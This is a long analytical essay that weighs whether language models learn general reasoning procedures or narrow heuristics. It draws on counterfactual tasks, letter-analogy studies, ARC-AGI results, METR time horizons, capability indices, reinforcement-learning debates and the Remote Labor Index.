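Wu, Qiu and colleagues set out the design for these counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because each column, plus any carry, adds up to nine. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10.

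A wrong answer could also mean that the model misunderstood the instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that depends on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (after 28 comes 30). If the original and altered tasks are equally hard, a model that passes the check and uses a general procedure should score about the same on both.

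### Eleven altered tasks

Wu and colleagues tested four models on eleven tasks. The table shows some results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when they told it to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 replaced base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | List positions started at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
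| Drawing logical conclusions | The premises contradicted common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Turning compass directions into coordinates | The map turned through 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule was reversed | 100% | 61.0% |

Guessing would have scored about 50 percent on the chess task, because half the openings were legal, and GPT-4 did little better than that on the altered version. Misunderstanding the changed rules explains little of its poor performance, since it passed the comprehension check every time for chess and 90 percent of the time for base-9. It still beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite.

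GPT-4 also did better when the altered condition was common. Its addition scores were 60.2 percent in base 8 and 74 percent in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 56.5 percent in base 11. Column addition is no easier in base 16 than in base 11, so this pattern supports the heuristics view.

Low scores could also come from independent errors in each column. If GPT-4 had the same chance of error in every column, its accuracy on four-digit sums should have been the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums.

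| Base | Two-digit score | Four-digit score if slips are independent | Actual four-digit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 36.2% | 24.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 96.4% | 83.4% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 31.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 54.8% | 9.1% |

GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 almost perfectly matches what independent errors would predict, but the match may be luck, because the same calculation predicts 24 percent for three-digit sums and GPT-4 scored 32.2 percent. In base 16, its accuracy fell far more than independent errors would predict, as you would expect if it knew many short sums but had no reliable way to add longer numbers.

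Putting sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on two-digit sums in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 percent. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples can't have supplied many of the answers. They showed the steps, and GPT-4 could usually follow them on new numbers. This is fairly good evidence that it could carry out the procedure, even though it often failed to do so without examples.

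Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they suggested that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they were rushed, though not if they had enough time. They also acknowledged that the altered versions could be slightly harder, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. To judge how much of a drop in a model's score is due to this difficulty, researchers need to give both versions to people too.

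### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The best-known comparison with humans comes from a dispute about letter puzzles. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most types of these puzzles, and argued that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

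Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing familiar sequences. They gave it an invented alphabet that began x y l k w b f z t n. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t becomes b f z n, because n comes after t. They also tested sequences with letters two places apart. GPT-3 did worse on these versions, and they concluded that the original evidence might not support the claim.

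Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 263 people and three GPT models on analogy puzzles after reordering between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replacing the letters with symbols. On simple puzzles, people stayed accurate while the models' scores fell sharply. On more complex ones, both did badly even with the normal alphabet, so the comparison was less informative.

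Lewis and Mitchell found that in puzzles about grids of digits, moving the blank square away from its usual corner hurt the models' performance but not people's, while replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. The same model can therefore cope with one alteration and fail at another, so it is risky to judge generality from a single kind of change. Lewis and Mitchell asked for immediate answers and didn't test chain of thought or reasoning models.

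Webb and colleagues had already replied to earlier versions of these criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that GPT-4 understood the analogies but had trouble counting through an unfamiliar alphabet. When they let it count by running code, it did about as well as people. This supports their explanation, but the result is for a model with tools. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could usually name the next letter in an invented alphabet, so difficulty with counting probably doesn't fully explain the models' errors.

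More recent models have done much better. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet.

| Model | Letters next to each other | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
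| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in an earlier study | not given | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored above 99 percent on the easier version, so the scrambled alphabet can have lowered its score by less than one percentage point at most. The other results are harder to interpret because Long and colleagues didn't test the normal alphabet, and a model with a low score may have found the puzzles difficult in any alphabet. The weaker models were also very uneven. When the letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3 percent of the puzzles about repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, despite its overall score of 62.7 percent.

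Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, which came from a test that Webb and colleagues had already published, so some models may have seen similar puzzles in training. Using a new alphabet for every puzzle would make this less likely to affect the results.

### Word problems with different details

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models' scores varied from one set of 100 problems to another and generally fell when the numbers changed.

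Random slips would cause some of this variation in scores. A model with an 80 percent chance of solving each problem would usually score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100. Luck doesn't explain why average scores would fall when the numbers are changed, but the new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, which could lower them.

The researchers found much larger drops when they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65 percent, and by about 17 percentage points for o1-preview. These models seem to have learned to use every number in a word problem, which works for most school exercises. Some pupils would probably make the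 same mistake, so a human comparison would have made the result more informative.

Training models to reason doesn't always remove such weaknesses. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers replaced the central rule in each problem with a false one and accepted only answers that followed the false rule. Both models' scores fell sharply. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 95 percent of them solvable, so faulty questions can't explain much of the drop. But the larger model had only 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models of late 2026.

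### Stacking blocks under other names

In 2024, some of eggsyntax's strongest evidence against general reasoning in AI models came from block-stacking puzzles, in which the solver has to turn one arrangement of blocks into another by moving them one at a time. Researchers can disguise the puzzle by changing its vocabulary but not its logic. One version describes a "pain object" and lets one object "feast" another. The disguise doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because it treats the names as arbitrary labels.

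Language models had solved at most 57.6 percent of the ordinary puzzles. They solved 0.8 percent of the disguised ones without an example and 4.3 percent with one. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, which solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, as eggsyntax reported in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*.

The gap between the ordinary and disguised scores shrank only from about 53 to 45 percentage points, but the disguised score rose from less than a tenth of the ordinary score to more than half of it. The ratio is more informative about generality, because a model that relied only on familiar wording should have stayed close to zero on the disguised puzzles however good it became at ordinary ones.

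The disguise may also have made the puzzles harder in an unintended way. In a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax pointed out that phrases such as "pain object" conflict with normal English usage, which is what language models are best at. Another version used random strings of letters and digits as names, and eggsyntax thought people would find it nearly incomprehensible too. A person solving it would probably start by giving the objects sensible names. A reasoning model can do that in its chain of thought, but a model that has to answer immediately can't.

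In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, from late 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave three leading models a range of planning problems in a formal language. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary problems as LAMA, a well-established planning program. All three models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, but the drops were smaller than earlier studies had found in older models.

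### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Researchers can also keep the rules and make a puzzle bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles of increasing size, including block-stacking and the Towers of Hanoi. The models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Close to that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi hardly helped.

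The last result seems especially damaging, because following an algorithm should be easier than finding one. But Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the failures came from the test itself. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at about ten tokens a move is more than 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one.

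Lawsen also pointed out that some of the other puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had still counted failures on those versions against the models.

The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for the largest river crossings, but the objection about output limits explains only some of the Hanoi results. Eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens, well within the limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, found that models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they worked through the puzzle a few moves at a time. It also found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Writing a Hanoi program is weak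 evidence of reasoning, since textbooks contain many such programs.

These failures look more like losing track of a long task than not knowing the procedure. The perfect 20-disk run described earlier fits this explanation, because each agent had to make only one move at a time. For forecasts of long projects, however, the distinction matters little unless developers can fix one problem more easily than the other.

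### ARC, from grids to games

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to be unfamiliar. In the first two versions of ARC, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles have no familiar counterparts, so models' scores are usually compared with people's.

GPT-4o scored 9 percent and o1-preview 21.2 percent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original version. In November 2024, eggsyntax put the chance at 20 percent that language models alone would reach the 85 percent needed for the prize before hybrid systems did. The next month, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88 percent on a hidden set, at a cost of roughly $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90 percent at $12 per puzzle. The cost was lower mostly because it made fewer attempts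 in parallel.

ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles, and scores on it stayed low for longer, at least in the annual competition, where entries must run on limited hardware. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 percent, at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2026 the winner scored 91.25 percent and three other teams passed 85 percent, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

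*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such entry, which scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard without internet access. Several agents write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, then another agent inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The system therefore produces an explicit procedure for each puzzle, but it can also make many guesses and discard the ones that fail.

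A model may not need to be general to get a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. This is higher than the winning score of 2025, though on a different set of puzzles. Such a small model is unlikely to be a general reasoner, so fairly narrow methods must be able to solve some of the puzzles.

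ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid and a list of permitted actions but isn't told the rules or the goal. To score 100 percent, an AI system has to finish every level in no more actions than the median person who completed it.

The scores rose within months. They depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the game and stores information between moves. The standard harness from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

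| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The March and July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

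### Whether the harness or the model deserves the credit

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to treating 99.9 percent as the model's own achievement. The harness clearly matters, since Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 35.2 percent in the standard harness and 96.7 percent with the adapter. But according to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves what Astra has already worked out and doesn't supply the rules of any game. Astra still had to discover the rules, so the adapter score is reasonable evidence about the system that OpenAI can deploy. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

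Other harnesses give the model more help. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent without this harness and 95.35 percent with it, with no retraining. This suggests that the July models could already find the rules of an unfamiliar game if a harness organised their work. But it's weaker evidence than the Astra result, because anyone could study the public games in advance, and the team reran games with low scores and kept the better attempt.

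Astra did some of this organising itself. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, added separate programs for combat and moving guards, and then compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to what eggsyntax meant by applying careful reasoning in novel situations. Astra also assembled a procedure for a particular problem, which a stock of finished procedures wouldn't explain.

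### How people do on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public, at least two people completed each game. ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", though a typical person can't necessarily finish all of them. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. People had one attempt at each game, in 90-minute sessions.

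Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could win. This would have fitted Chollet's argument that models have skills but acquire new ones inefficiently. But with the adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence against ARC Prize's expectation, but it doesn't settle Chollet's larger point, because counting actions within a game leaves out Astra's enormous experience from training.

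People still cost much less per game than Astra. The run in which Astra scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817. It used only games that aren't public, which number at most 110 of the 135, so it cost at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Why a gap closes

No version of ARC has exposed a lasting gap in models' abilities. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and less than two to do well on ARC-AGI-2 in the competition, and GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the benchmark's launch. Results on the altered alphabets and disguised blocks were similar, since older models failed badly but reasoning models recovered much or all of the lost performance.

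But, as with other tasks that critics had called impossible, developers may have closed these gaps by training for them rather than by making models more general. The best ARC-AGI-2 entries of 2025 needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24 percent. ARC Prize (2025) also found signs that a leading model had been trained on ARC data. While solving puzzles, a version of Gemini 3 referred to the colours that ARC normally uses, although its prompt contained only numbers. Developers could also have trained models on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, or built thousands of similar ones for training. Astra was scored on games that weren't public, so it can't have memorised them, but it may have trained extensively on similar games.

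Testers can tell these explanations apart by altering the task again. Suppose a developer trains a model on addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. A tester can switch to base 13, then reverse the order of the digits, then do both at once. The model's score should drop each time if it has learned only the versions it practised, but if it has learned how carrying works, it should only need to be told the new rule. Testers can also give people the same test to measure how much harder the new version is.

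The most informative score is therefore an existing model's score when a new kind of test first appears, before developers can train for it. The leading models of March 2026 failed almost completely on one such test, ARC-AGI-3. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. These low scores support the view that those models rely on heuristics, although the success of Zeng and colleagues' harness suggests that poor organisation was part of the problem.

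Astra and the other leading models of late 2026 haven't yet faced a comparable change of format. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Forecasters could record their predictions now for how those models will score on it before any retraining. A score close to the human level would be much better evidence of general procedures than another rise on ARC-AGI-3, while a fall back to almost zero would suggest that much of the progress on ARC-AGI-3's games came from practice at games.

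## What rising benchmark scores say about generality

Most forecasts depend more on scores that have risen for years than on any single new test. But scores should rise whether models learn heuristics or algorithms, and they can even rise at the same rate. Suppose two models attempt tasks of a hundred steps. The first has separate rules that cover 99 percent of the steps, and it always fails at the others. The second has a procedure for every step but makes random errors 1 percent of the time. If the steps that the first model's rules don't cover are spread randomly across tasks, each model completes about 37 percent of the tasks. A year later, the first model's rules cover 99.5 percent of steps and the second makes errors half as often. Both scores rise to about 61 percent, and the length of task that each completes half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138.

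A tester could tell the models apart by repeating the test. The first would complete the same 37 of the 100 tasks every time, while the second would complete a different selection each time and, over six rounds, more than 90 at least once. The models should also differ on subjects their developers hadn't trained them for, since extra rules for programming are little help with anything else. A forecaster who wants to judge generality from benchmarks therefore has to look at which tasks a model fails and how far its gains extend to other subjects.

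### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, because METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve that amounts to

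chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent should complete half-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and eight-hour tasks 20 percent of the time.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. The long tasks METR has in mind are jobs like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

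METR also reports GPT-5's results on repeated attempts at the same tasks. The model had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3 percent of the time.

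GPT-5's failures therefore depended much more on the particular task than on luck. This is good evidence that random slips aren't the whole explanation, but only modest evidence for the heuristics view. You'd expect this pattern from an incomplete set of rules, but a model with a sound general procedure will also fail repeatedly at a task if it lacks a fact that the task requires. Similarly, a cybersecurity expert could fail every time at a machine-learning task that takes a specialist two hours.

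### What the trend shows

The original paper found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed this mainly to greater reliability, better logical reasoning, better tool use and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes, by noticing that something has failed and trying another approach, is useful in almost any task. If models have learned to do this in general, and not just for familiar error messages, they have learned the kind of procedure that the general-procedures view predicts.

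In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the horizons of 14 models again.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

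The recent trend became steeper mostly because METR changed the tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so measure a slightly different trend. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only 5 had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the others.

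The models soon outgrew these tasks too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then built longer tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The 12-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks, so comparing them would not give a valid growth rate.

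A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold each year, compared with just over threefold if it doubles every seven months. The doubling time seems to be more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times could more than double them or cut them by more than half. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

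Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and o3 about two hours, so leading models passed through this easier range between early 2023 and early 2025. The uneven scale may explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to more than a day.

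A rise in METR's time horizon could still have a narrow cause. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that developers can turn any task a computer can grade into a training environment. To avoid overestimating what models do in real work, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the ones AI companies build for training. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A small amount of training on such contests might therefore have raised a model's horizon without making it better at anything else.

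*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, suggests that the faster trend came from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of the companies' computing budgets, but METR's November figure doesn't show one. AI itself may also be contributing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. Neither explanation requires models to have become more general. The trend is strong evidence that models will soon complete longer software tasks that have automatic tests, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

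### One factor behind many scores

If models were learning separate rules for each subject, you might expect a model's score on one benchmark to tell you little about its score on another. In fact the scores rise and fall together. The research institute Epoch AI uses this to combine many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability number, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and the predicted score is

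score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is two points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88 percent, and a model two points below should score 12 percent. The index represents each model's capability with a single number by design, so it is evidence of a general ability only to the extent that this number predicts the model's scores.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tested this in 2025 with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few underlying scores that best reproduce a large table of results. The most important component was general: models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on nearly all the others. The next component mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were better at working as agents, and worse at mathematics and image tasks, than their general level would suggest.

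Psychologists find a similar general factor in people's test scores, but the factor in models' scores may have a different explanation. Children with bigger feet read better because both feet and reading ability grow with age, and release dates could create the same kind of correlation between benchmark scores. A model from 2026 has usually had more computing power, more data and more training in every popular subject than a model from 2024. It would score higher in all of these subjects even if each improvement came from separate training and didn't help with anything else.

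A fairer test would compare models of about the same age and training budget. If those best at programming are also best at subjects their developers neglected, shared effort is a poor explanation for the general factor. The Claude component suggests that a developer's priorities affect what its models are good at, since Anthropic has concentrated on programming and agents. This weakens the general factor as evidence for general procedures, but developers' priorities don't fully explain it. They differ a good deal, so a model trained in unrelated skills should have much more uneven scores than most models do.

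### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new procedures

Developers give models most of their practice on tasks that a computer can check, so it matters a great deal what models learn from it. In 2025, Yue and colleagues started a dispute about this with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to several hundred attempts at each problem instead of one, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

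If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that it solves the problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises p from 2 to 80 percent makes the model far more useful, but the model could already reach the answer without that training.

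Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but that the original models solved more of the problems when given many attempts. They concluded that the training had made models more likely to use reasoning they already had and had not taught them new kinds. In some cases it had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

One reply was that the original models might have reached some correct answers by luck. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by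 hand and found valid solutions, so luck can explain only part of their result.

Another reply was that the training had been too short and too narrow. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, reports training a small model for much longer on a mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt the researchers allowed. It improved most on tasks where the original had done worst.

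Yuan, Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They first taught a model a set of operations on strings of letters, such as reversing or repeating them, under meaningless names. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two operations in a row. The model became better at applying longer chains than any it had practised, and the skill carried over to a different kind of task if it already knew that task's basic operations. Training it to imitate correct solutions didn't have the same effect. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure for combining skills, although in a much simpler setting than real work.

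The dispute matters less for forecasts than it might seem, because small gains in reliability compound over long tasks. A model with a 90 percent chance of getting each step right completes a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training then makes each step more reliable, a tester who looked only at whole tasks could wrongly conclude that the model had learned a new procedure.

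Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that much larger reinforcement learning runs could plausibly have produced an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, the horizon's doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, from about 185 the year before, and there had been no very large jump. This is some evidence that extensive practice on checkable tasks doesn't suddenly give a model a general way of working, but it provides little evidence about whether models learn one slowly.

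### Work that a computer can't mark

If training on tasks with checkable answers teaches models to reason in general, the gap between their performance on those tasks and on work that is hard to grade should narrow as models improve, even if it never disappears.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other subjects, including self-driving and operating a computer by looking at its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in those subjects too, but from very different levels. Horizons for software and mathematics were similar, while those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Similar growth from different levels is compatible with either view, because companies may have been training models in all these subjects at once.

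Benchmark scores also depend on how the work is marked. Automatic tests can show that a program gives the right outputs, but a colleague would also want it to be readable, properly documented and easy to change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an agent real issues from large open-source projects, and the agent did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests marked it. These were ordinary programming problems with public discussions and clear descriptions, so unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap. The agent had learned the parts of the job that a test can check better than the rest.

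In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that call for judgement in AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. News accounts differ on whether any of the designs was useful.

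Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation, and that they are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap between the two kinds of task is what we would expect if models learn heuristics, but the improvement on both is easier to explain if they learn general procedures. It is then less clear why models that can complete a day's programming are so much worse at designing an evaluation. Perhaps this is because designing a good one depends on knowing which evaluations METR's researchers already have and what they would learn from a new one, which a skilled outsider might also struggle with. A model could also have good general procedures for solving a problem but no good way of judging which problem is worth solving.

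Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the institute, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Even when a single capability number ranks models correctly, an employer may not be able to tell from it whether the best one is good enough for a particular job.

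*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how long a task their models can complete 80 percent of the time in real use. For the same models, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated that the best model available on September 1 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. The gap had grown since June.

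This seems to weaken the case for extending METR's line to ordinary work, but there are several objections, some of which Naam discusses. The benchmark horizons are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements. Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies, hasn't published comparable data. And some real tasks may be impossible because the instructions are wrong or a necessary file is missing. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, no model can reach 80 percent. A 50 percent horizon would be a better basis for comparison because impossible tasks would affect it much less.

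Even if these objections reduced the ratio from 33 to 5, a forecaster would still have to shorten any estimate for real research substantially. That gap wouldn't show that models use heuristics, because real tasks also depend on background knowledge that a new employee would lack, and METR takes its human times from people with little prior context. An experiment could test this by giving models the missing background in writing. If their horizon then rose close to the benchmark level, missing information would explain most of the gap. If it stayed at a few minutes, the models probably hadn't learned procedures that work outside tidy tasks.

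### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, provides the best evidence that gains have spread beyond checkable tasks. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

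When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about 6 of the 240. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had finished nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game with its own harness, scored about 21 percent. The ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game is evidently not enough to produce good architectural drawings.

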